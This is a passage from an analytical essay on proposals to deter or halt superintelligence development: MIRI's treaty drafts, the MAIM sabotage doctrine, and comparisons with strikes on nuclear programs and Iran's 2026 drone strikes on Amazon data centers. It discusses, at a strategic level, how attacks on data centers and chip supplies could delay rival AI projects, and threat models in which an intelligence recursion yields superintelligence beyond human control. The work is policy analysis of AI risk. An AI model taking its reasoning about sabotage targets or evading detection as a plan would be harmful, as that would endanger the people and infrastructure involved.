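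Members would also promise not to treat a properly conducted strike as aggression or retaliate against it. But the promise would bind only states that sign, and a likely target is a state that has refused to. The legal justification for striking such a state would rest on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, which the proposal stretches to cover preemptive action because of the scale and speed of the danger.

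Similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. The drafters say they wrote it into the treaty because the treaty's effectiveness depends on deterrence and because explicit rules can limit abuse.

In November 2025, MIRI's own governance researchers produced a longer proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), for a ban led by the United States and China. They argue that the ban has to cover every country, because an American pause alone might give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

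Their agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that many near-frontier models of 2025 slightly exceeded. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the world's AI chips and closing the factories would give much more warning, because a cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, which makes enforcement more important because a state that openly broke the agreement could move fast.

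Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so their case does not depend on Yudkowsky's near-certainty. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. This premise is better supported than Yudkowsky's, but it strengthens the case for a treaty more than the case for bombing a country that stays out of one. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

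MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement describes targeted cyber or military action as an extreme measure, subject to review by an Executive Council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act by unanimous consent, so a finding against either country would seem to require that country's own vote. The draft on the book's website has a council of fifteen that can decide by majority, which would let the other members rule against an attacker. The two-country council better reflects who holds power, but it offers little protection against misuse by either country.

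### The sabotage regime that MIRI analyzes

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a May 2025 paper by MIRI researchers, examines a world of mutual sabotage but doesn't recommend it. In its "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, countries keep their AI weak because each expects its rivals to disrupt anything stronger. This might happen without a signed agreement.

The scenario is stable only if states can detect a dangerous project and stop it before the developer finishes. The time the developer needs is the AI equivalent of nuclear breakout time. States could improve their chances by monitoring each other more closely. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

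According to the analysis, AI developers would need security good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let rival governments spy on and sabotage them. Sabotage might also stop working after a while, as each side fixed the weaknesses its rivals had used. Within months of Stuxnet's discovery, for example, Microsoft had patched the Windows flaws that the worm exploited.

MIRI's researchers judge the risk of war to be high in this scenario and low under the internationally agreed halt they favor. They also think the world would remain at risk of losing control of AI, because countries that had stopped fearing each other might still rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons.

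With enough monitoring and fewer data centers, the researchers write, the sabotage regime would come to resemble an agreed system for halting AI. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise see deterrence as a path to enforceable agreements. The important difference between MAIM and the treaties is that states attacking to enforce a treaty would have accepted the same limits as everyone else, while under MAIM a state could sabotage its rival and keep building powerful AI itself. The victim would then have good reason to see the attack as an attempt to win the race.

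### What governments say

American officials talk about winning the AI race. The *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". An executive order that November compared the national AI effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. In September 2026 Donald Trump told a reporter, "Whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion article that cites the MAIM paper against him.

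That month the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax" and said a slowdown would benefit only China. Chinese state media accused Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of using Cold War tactics to preserve American dominance, though neither side was talking about sabotage.

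MAIM implies that American policy invites an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues made the same argument about a congressional commission's earlier proposal for a Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. They warned that satellites could easily spot such a facility and that it would be vulnerable to a preemptive strike. No government is publicly known to have attacked an AI project for this reason, or to have adopted any of these proposals for sabotage or strikes. Iran has struck commercial data centers, but as retaliation in a war.

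The closest thing to official planning that is publicly known is the scenario exercise that the Center for a New American Security recommended in August 2026. Governments may be doing more in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on rivals' technology and preparing cyberattacks against it are ordinary work for intelligence agencies and cyber commands, and need no new policy. If covert sabotage succeeded, outsiders might also see only a disappointing model.

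### The nuclear episodes they cite

The table lists the nuclear episodes to which these writers appeal, with the outcome of each.

| Episode | Who cites it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Allied sabotage of Germany's program, Second World War | *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Modest delays to a program that was probably failing anyway |
| American thinking about crippling China's program, early 1960s | Hendrycks and colleagues | No attack; China tested a bomb in 1964 |
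| American and British bombing of Iraq, 1998 | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Iraq had already ended its nuclear program in 1991 |
| Stuxnet and other cyberattacks on Iran | Hendrycks and colleagues, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Stuxnet delayed one plant by about a year and the uranium stockpile little or not at all |
| American cyber sabotage of North Korea's program | *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | North Korea has nuclear weapons |
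| American action against Iran, including the strikes of June 2025 | Hendrycks and Khoja, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for, a second war eight months later |

The writers mostly use these episodes to show that governments attack or sabotage each other's weapons programs. The episodes do show this, but they are a poor choice of evidence that such attacks cause long delays. The lists in the draft treaty and in MIRI's scenario also leave out Osirak and al-Kibar, the clearest tests of what a single raid can do.

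The treaty drafters borrow more from nuclear diplomacy than from attacks on nuclear programs. Their opening article follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but goes further, requiring members to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. They take much of their system of inspections and information sharing from the International Atomic Energy Agency and arms control treaties. Nuclear diplomacy has a better record than bombing, although four countries built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it. The drafters consider even one such exception intolerable for superintelligence, so they also provide for the use of force.

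Hendrycks and colleagues also recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Nobody carried out his proposal or the American plan against China, and the world has lived with both countries' nuclear weapons since. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that coexistence was possible because other states could deter Moscow and Beijing, whereas a state with superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals.

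## Could an attack set back an AI project as it can a reactor?

Attacks on nuclear programs caused the longest delays when the target could not replace what it had lost, as in Syria. An AI project's buildings and chips cost far more than the reactors Israel bombed and take a long time to replace. But the model it produces is a computer file, which its owner can copy before an attack, and the project's researchers could resume work anywhere with enough chips.

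### The parts compared

| | Nuclear program | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Main sites | One reactor, or a few enrichment plants | A few very large data centers, and many smaller ones that could take over some of the work |
| Scarce input | Uranium-235 or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Product | Metal or gas that inspectors can weigh | Model weights, which anyone with access can copy |
| Method | Mostly public, but hard to carry out | Partly public, partly in researchers' heads |
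| What satellites show | Large buildings, unless the state disguises or buries them | The building and its power supply, but not what it is computing |

The largest AI sites are easy to find. According to The Intercept, Amazon's $11 billion data center in Indiana holds 500,000 chips that helped build Anthropic's model Claude. The Modern War Institute lists American plans for campuses of 7.2 gigawatts in Montana and 11 gigawatts in Texas, while an older data center might draw 20 megawatts. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), a Middle East Institute analysis, puts the cost of one gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion. At that price the Texas campus would cost at least $330 billion if completed.

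These sites also use so much power that they are hard to hide. A cascade able to finish enriching Iran's 60% uranium for a bomb fits in a modest tunnel. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs roughly 150 megawatts and gives off nearly all of it as heat. A developer could put the chips inside a mountain, but the power lines and much of the cooling equipment would stay outside, where an attacker could hit them. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja think developers cannot easily move frontier data centers underground.

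Very few suppliers could replace the chips. No rival yet matches the training chips of the American company Nvidia, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), and Nvidia relies on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make its most advanced ones. The US government decides which foreign buyers may have them. A strike on a Chinese data center could therefore destroy chips that China would struggle to buy again, much as Syria had no obvious source for a second reactor except North Korea. An American company that lost its chips could order more, though it would have to wait its turn or outbid other customers.

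A model's weights are harder to destroy than the equipment or material in a nuclear program. Developers save copies during training, so an attack destroys only the work done since the last copy, provided they keep that copy elsewhere. Finished weights need no more training and can be stored in several countries, whereas Iran's 60% enriched uranium, most of which probably survived the 2025 bombing, needs further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

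A model's weights still need computers to run on. The Modern War Institute estimates that serving a model to its users takes about half as much power as training it, and the owner can spread the work over many sites. So the weights keep some of their value after an attack on the largest data center, whereas Syria's fuel rods were useless without a reactor.

### The case that sabotage is recoverable

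In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work, and judge that the threat to sabotage AI projects clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three. One of those three is near-certainty that an attack will succeed. Cyberattacks might not stop a project completely. A state could rebuild a destroyed data center, move the training to another one or spread it over several. It might also put a military project in a hardened underground site. A state that had fallen behind could also steal the leader's model weights, which they think China could very likely do if it wanted to.

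After an attack, a state could rebuild, move the training run to another site, spread it across several sites, or build a hardened site, but these take very different lengths of time. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), builders began a one-gigawatt cluster in 2025 and expected the first fifth of it to open in 2026, so rebuilding even part of a large site takes about a year. Moving a training run could take weeks, but only if another site has enough linked chips and its owner will clear other work off them. Training one model across distant sites is slower, because the chips exchange data constantly. A hardened site takes longer to build than an ordinary one. A state could recover quickly only if it had prepared spare capacity before the attack, as Iran had with its stored centrifuges.

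Theft of model weights complicates the argument. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, wrote that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Copying the leader's model does give a trailing state what it would want from an attack, without destroying anything. But the same theft would defeat an attack meant to keep anyone from having the model.

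### Net delay in months

The net-delay model, (R + D)/k − R, works for an AI project if work is measured in months. R is the work left, D is the work the attack adds, and k is the factor by which the pace changes afterward. The table shows the net delay in months for three levels of damage to a hypothetical leading project twelve months from its goal. All the inputs are invented.

| What the attack costs | Pace unchanged | Pace up by a quarter | Pace down by a fifth |
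|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months of work, because training moves to other sites | 3 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 9 months, because the developer has to replace its main site | 9 | 4.8 | 14.3 |
| 18 months, because it also cannot get new chips | 18 | 12 | 25.5 |

Whether these delays matter depends on the gap between rivals. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. On that estimate, a trailing state would need to cause a delay of about that length to catch up. If the developer moved its training elsewhere, the attack would not cause that much delay unless the project also slowed down. Even a developer that lost its main site would stay ahead if it raised its pace by more than a sixth.

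Such an increase looks achievable. Leading AI companies are already racing, so they have less slack than Iraq had in 1981. But a government frightened by an attack could order that the country's customer-serving chips and the clusters of competing companies all be used for one project.

Even a short delay to a rival's project would help a leading state by lengthening its lead. Writers who want a worldwide ban would need a longer delay. Yudkowsky thinks humanity may need decades to learn to control superintelligence, and no delay in the table comes close to that.

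The result changes if AI systems are doing the research. Iraq's scientists survived the raid on Osirak and went to work on something else. In an intelligence recursion, most of the researchers would be programs running on the project's chips, so destroying the chips would also remove most of the workforce. If a recursion had two months to go, and an attack destroyed three months of work and halved the pace, the attack would delay it by eight months. This is the best technical argument for making the recursion MAIM's redline.

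An attack can set back an AI project only if rivals have time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, while David Abecassis of MIRI argues that it could take days to weeks. An attacker would also have to estimate R from outside. The IAEA publishes conversion times for plutonium and uranium, but nobody has a comparable table for AI models. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI progress has no equivalent of a missile launch, and that a rival may be unable to judge how dangerous a model is even when its developer works in the open.

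### Why the growth of computing favors the defender

A destroyed reactor is gone until someone builds another, but a country with a growing stock of chips can replace its losses through deliveries it had already planned. Suppose a country's stock doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it, while deliveries of new chips continue as planned. The country is back to its old stock in about eleven months. A project that needs twice the old stock has to wait about eighteen months instead of twelve. One that needs eight times the old stock is delayed by less than two months, because by then the new chips far outnumber those destroyed.

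An attack on data centers alone does little to delay a project that still has years to run. An attack on chip factories keeps the stock of chips from growing, but it doesn't set back a project that already has all the chips it needs. To stop a project at any stage, an attacker would have to hit both the data centers and the factories, and then prevent repairs.

### Hundreds of targets

Destroying 90% of a large country's AI chips would require attacking a great many sites. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organization RAND, Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier made the same objection to MAIM.

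The number of targets an attacker must hit depends on its aim. A single company's training run may occupy one campus, so one strike or one well-placed saboteur might be enough to interrupt it. Stopping a whole country means hitting hundreds of targets, including every cluster that could take over the work, as well as power plants, factories and laboratories. Mazarr's objection is therefore strong against using force to keep a rival from building superintelligence, but weaker against a limited attack meant to gain a few months.

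Iran's war with its neighbors gives a rough idea of the effort an attack would take. Soliman reports that Iran launched 5,208 drones by 6 May 2026 and that 253 got through, about one in twenty. At that rate an attacker would need around 6,000 drones to hit 300 targets once each, and destroying a campus would take more than one hit. American and Chinese forces have much better weapons, but they would have to cross an ocean to use them.

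Writers at RAND want there to be even more targets. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure and build in redundancy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also argue for an AI industry resilient enough to withstand attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja think attackers would have easier targets. They describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax", which leaves their information open to a well-resourced state. They also think the supply of top AI hardware is fragile and that a powerful state could cut it off for months or even years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company in a race can hardly spare.

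The point about supply is the stronger of the two. TSMC has few advanced factories, and losing them would hurt every American developer at once. But a blockade or a strike on Taiwan would be a far bigger step than sabotaging a rival's data center. It would also work best years before a project was finished, when governments would have the least evidence that it was dangerous. Lax security makes a training run easier to sabotage, but the victim can tighten security after the first incident, as Iran did after Stuxnet. Lax security also makes it easier for others to steal the weights and continue the work with them.

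### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Iran has attacked the kind of building that houses a frontier AI project. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, its drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says it is highly likely that Iran chose the UAE sites deliberately. It places the strikes before sunrise, but AWS's log gives the first impact as 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026) converts to 4:30 p.m. in the UAE.

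AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate sites that back each other up. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. Standard disaster recovery plans failed because they relied on neighboring zones and several went down together, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Banks, payment companies and consumer services across the region had outages.

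The computers seem to have suffered less damage than the buildings. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech report, cites an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider, which lists 14 server racks out of service in the building that took the direct hit and five more damaged. The strike also damaged the structure, power and cooling failed, and water from the fire-suppression system got in. Like a centrifuge plant, a data center depends on supporting equipment that an attacker can break without hitting the most expensive parts.

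Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS immediately warned that recovery would be "prolonged". The war then interrupted the repairs. A second zone in Bahrain went down in April, which took the whole region offline, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports a later cruise missile strike there. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to ship.

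On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS admitted that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes AWS as saying that the damage had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

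Most customers lost much less than Amazon did because they had moved to other regions before the losses became permanent, some by restoring backups. Careem, a Middle Eastern ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its services overnight and reported a full recovery the next day. Other customers lost their data for good. The outcome depended on whether a customer had a copy elsewhere and somewhere to run it.

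### Threats to Stargate, and the money

Iran then threatened larger targets. In late March its Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies as potential targets, including large American technology companies and G42, the UAE's main AI company. Another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first strikes. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. The cluster is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus.

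Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September that the first phase would continue with extra protection against air attack. The UAE will probably spread the other four gigawatts over several locations instead of one ten-square-mile site. Officials were also considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Tom's Hardware reports that The Wall Street Journal found OpenAI had still not signed a lease well over a year after the announcement, though nobody has shown that the strikes were the reason.

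Investment in the Gulf has continued. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that work had generally continued on more than $100 billion of major AI projects there, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. The delays it describes came from worldwide equipment shortages and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. In July the United States widened the UAE's access to advanced chips, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected the chips to be lost.

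Soliman argues that Iran wanted to frighten investors and failed, because Gulf governments can wait decades for a return and put up much of the capital themselves. He concedes that American cloud companies, which answer to shareholders every quarter, have been more cautious. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened "enforcement" against anyone who gives money, land or energy to AI firms that Iran considers complicit in attacks on it, so investors still face this risk. But so far the strikes seem to have changed the design of the Gulf's data centers more than how much governments and companies are willing to spend on them.

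### Services rather than AI development

Iran's attack is weak evidence of how long a strike would delay an AI project, because it did not hit one. The damaged AWS zones provided general computing, storage and databases to businesses and governments. No AI developer has reported losing a training run there, and the chips in Indiana used to help build Claude were thousands of miles away. Iran does not seem to have been trying to slow anyone's AI research either. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies, to disrupt daily life, and perhaps to hinder or learn about military uses of the cloud. The Intercept notes that it is unclear whether any military was using the sites.

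A training run would also be much harder to move than a ride-hailing service. Careem needed a small share of an ordinary data center, and Amazon had other data centers ready. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of linked AI chips, and few places have that many idle. The developer's recovery might look more like Amazon's own, which was incomplete after six months. But Amazon was repairing buildings in a war zone and could serve its customers from elsewhere, so it had less reason to hurry than a government that feared losing a race.

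Ukraine's attacks on the Russian technology company Yandex came closer to a test. According to reports summarized in Mint's *Decoded*, Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centers in October 2026, in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. The sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which date from 2020. The strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation. Ukraine later hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

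Russia has had trouble buying advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so, like Syria, it cannot easily replace what it lost. If any attack so far has set back a country's AI work, it is probably this one. But Mint calls the long-term effect on Russian AI uncertain, and the number of chips that survived is unclear.

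## Would the threat of attack make a rival slow down, or hide and hurry?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the expectation of sabotage will keep states from bidding for dominance, so that nobody has to carry it out. That hope would fail if rivals reacted as Iraq and Iran did to attacks on their nuclear programs. After 1981, Iraq gave its bomb effort more money and people and hid it. Since June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed sites, and more of its elite has come to favor a weapon. Both countries had already been bombed, so their behavior is better evidence about attacks than about threats. But MAIM's escalation ladder includes real sabotage well before open war, and a state that suffered it would be in a similar position.

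### What the threat adds

In an essay for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that even a believable threat would deter a rival. They argue that a state that defies the threat would at worst lose its program, which it would also lose by giving in. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their conclusion that the two outcomes carry "essentially the same costs". If so, a government might as well defy the threat.

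A little algebra shows what this argument depends on. Let S be the value to a state of stopping, W the value of reaching superintelligence first, V the value of ending up with a sabotaged project, and p the state's chance of succeeding despite the threat. The state gains by racing if

pW + (1 − p)V > S.

The threat of sabotage works only if a failed attempt would leave a state worse off than stopping. If the two outcomes are equally good, any chance of success makes racing the better choice, because winning is worth more than stopping. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how advocates of racing see the contest. A state that races alone gets 4, two states that both hold back get 3 each, and a state that holds back while the other races gets nothing. They warn that only the order of these numbers matters, so the following calculation is just an illustration. If a sabotaged state still gets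 3, even a 1% chance of success makes racing better than stopping. If it gets 2, it should race only if its chance of success is above one half. The threat also works only on a state that expects its rival to stop, since otherwise stopping is worth nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway, but argue that it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project even if nobody attacked, leaving less for research. They also want to tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, to give the state a reason to choose safer ones.

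The second reply is better. The RAND comparison assumes that stopping means giving up everything, but a state that stays short of a recursion keeps its data centers and its AI industry, which raises S. An open attack could also destroy equipment that serves ordinary customers, which lowers V. But both effects disappear if neither side can tell a recursion from the research just before it.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that sabotaging a training run can only slow a rival's project down. Sabotage is deterrence by denial, which persuades an opponent that its effort will fail. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens to leave the opponent worse off even if it succeeds. In two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both sides carried on at a reduced pace. Abecassis had yet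 to see a game in which even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that this is thin evidence, and players in a game risk nothing real. But he expects that a state relying on threats would have to turn to punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, because a modest delay would not deter a rival with a chance at world dominance.

He also argues, in MAIM's favor, that leaders often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment could deter them even when the expected payoff favored trying.

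Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* estimates the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, assuming that the United States leads and China makes the threats. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then attack, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. He multiplies these to get about 25%. But he counts China as having attacked only if the attack causes a six-month delay, so by his own definitions the chance of such a delay is about 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. All three inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows how an attack could delay a project without persuading anyone to stop.

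### Reasons to hurry

Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes could then prevent the strike. Moving faster raises p in the inequality above, which makes racing more attractive. Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that each government might expect its rival to attack as soon as the rival suspects a breakthrough, and decide to attack first.

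The nuclear record gives only limited support to the idea that pressure makes a state hurry. Iran did announce a large increase in its output of 60% enriched uranium after the IAEA's board censured it in November 2024. But Iraq, which set up a secret organization soon after the Osirak raid, did not expand it greatly until 1987, and nobody has detected a rush to a bomb in Iran since the bombing began. Both countries became more determined without immediately rushing, perhaps because a rush by a weakened program would have invited another attack.

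An American or Chinese AI project has less room to speed up than Iraq's program had. But the companies are mostly competing for business, and a foreign threat could turn that competition into a matter of national survival. Delaney expects the American government to get more involved in AI development if China attacks it, much as Iraq's program gained an organization and a budget after the raid.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, because a government that feared being dominated would consider an early attack even if no one had written a doctrine about it. They think that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' models. Under MAIM, they argue, governments would at least discuss their redlines and escalate in steps.

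This is a fair reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful world, but a weaker one to Mazarr, who compares MAIM with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI development. He reports that officials in neither country now seem to fear a sudden, decisive loss, and that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual. If he is right, announcing a policy of sabotage could strengthen a fear that is still weak. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that intelligence agencies on both sides already understand the stakes, keeping quiet would not prevent that fear. The public evidence favors Mazarr for now, though there is little of it about what the agencies think.

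### Knowing when to act

To attack at the right moment, a country has to know that a rival's project is dangerous. Arnold describes two possible mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing while China reached superintelligence.

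Arnold faults MAIM for relying too heavily on computing power, chips and data centers as signs of progress. He writes that governments should track these closely, but that progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Arnold also counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, each with some of its work spread out.

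If real bids for dominance were rare, many of the alarms raised by even good spies would be false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5% chance of starting a recursion in a given year. Its opponent's spies would detect 90% of real recursions and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would be true. If the chance of a recursion were 50%, nine in ten would be true. Their alarms are therefore most reliable when a recursion is already likely, which is when there is the least time to act on them.

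Abecassis thinks the time might be too short in any case. He writes that once AI systems can do all the research themselves, a rival has almost no margin for error, and a recursion might be over before anyone identified it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months to years. They add that if the redline proved too close to superintelligence, inspections would allow governments to set an earlier one.

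But governments would first have to get those inspections. The MAIM paper suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to act when a rival crosses a line unless it can tell that the line has been crossed, and it cannot tell without the inspections. He notes that the state could threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but the rival would have good reason to resist the blackmail.

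Iraq opened its nuclear sites to intrusive inspection only after losing a war, and defeat puts much more pressure on a government than a threat against a program that outsiders could barely see. Hendrycks and Khoja argue correctly that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, but a threat of attack gives a developer one more reason to hide its work.

### A redline approached by degrees

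MAIM's clearest redline is an intelligence recursion, as opposed to the AI-assisted research that companies already do. The laboratories are moving toward recursion in small steps. Anthropic's June 2026 account, *When AI builds itself*, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, describes CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from the code and data behind it. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

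The same account cites METR, an organization that measures how well models complete long tasks. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the most its tests could measure. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on how different progress would be if a decade's worth of research took a year or a month.

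By its own account, Anthropic has not crossed MAIM's line. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic places itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising but people still control the direction, which is a separate scenario from full recursive self-improvement.

A foreign government could not do much with the public figures. The Next Web's headline puts the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes at 80% and The Decoder's puts it at over 90%, and neither figure measures how much of the research people still direct. Uranium enrichment is easier to compare, because 60% means the same thing everywhere and inspectors can measure it. But this did not settle when to attack. Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021, and Israel did not openly bomb Iran's enrichment plants until 2025.

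The gradual approach lets a developer use what Abecassis, like Wildeford and Delaney, calls salami slicing. No single step looks serious enough to justify an attack, but together the steps produce what the rival feared.

Research could also speed up most sharply as AI takes over the last human tasks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's bottleneck is now the people who review Claude's code, an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slowest remaining part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Real research would speed up less than this because experiments need time and chips. A rival watching from outside would have trouble seeing whether people still did the last tasks.

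Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a redline need not be precise to deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds the example of Russia, which does not know exactly what one of its jets or drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. That uncertainty probably makes Russia more cautious.

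In both examples, though, the state under threat can easily stay well away from the line, because it has no ordinary need to attack power grids or fly into NATO airspace. AI companies, by contrast, automate research as a normal part of their business, and doing more of it usually improves their products. A vague threat against automated research would either cover most of the industry or let each company assume it hadn't crossed the line.

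Hendrycks and Khoja add that if verbal warnings fail, a rival would learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. This conflicts with another part of the proposal, which favors covert sabotage partly because a developer may mistake it for bad luck. For sabotage to work as a warning, the developer has to know that somebody attacked it, though not who. Iran's engineers blamed bad parts and each other for the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke, so those losses could not have warned them to stop.

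Abecassis would move the redline much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers, because outsiders can watch both. The world would then wait longer for some of the benefits of AI. This makes it easier to catch a state that crosses the line, but it lowers S in the inequality, since a state that respects the line gives up more. An earlier line would therefore need a stronger threat behind it, or an assurance that rivals were giving up as much.

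### Disperse, harden, conceal or open up

A threatened developer could spread its work over many sites. Iraq and Iran both tried this with their nuclear programs, and it protected mainly the sites that attackers had not found. Large data centers are easy to find, but dispersal would still force an attacker to hit more targets. It would also slow a training run, though Wildeford and Delaney expect this slowdown to shrink as methods for distributed training improve. The same methods would make a project harder to watch, which would make it more likely to be attacked by mistake or missed altogether.

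A developer could also harden its sites, as Iran did at Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain, though a data center's power lines and cooling equipment would stay exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening, together with a refusal to negotiate, as proof of hostile intent. Mazarr considers hardening stabilizing, as do Frelinger and Mueller. They draw on the Cold War, when each side protected its nuclear forces well enough that neither could gain by striking first. The comparison holds if superintelligence arrives slowly and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, because protecting an AI industry from attack would then pose no particular threat to rivals. It fails if a single project could give its owner lasting dominance. Protected missiles were useful mainly for retaliation, but protecting such a project would help its owner gain the dominance its rivals fear.

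Delaney writes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should favor remote data centers and oppose the very highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in and do limited damage. He says those who would rather the United States race should instead favor hardened sites and distributed training.

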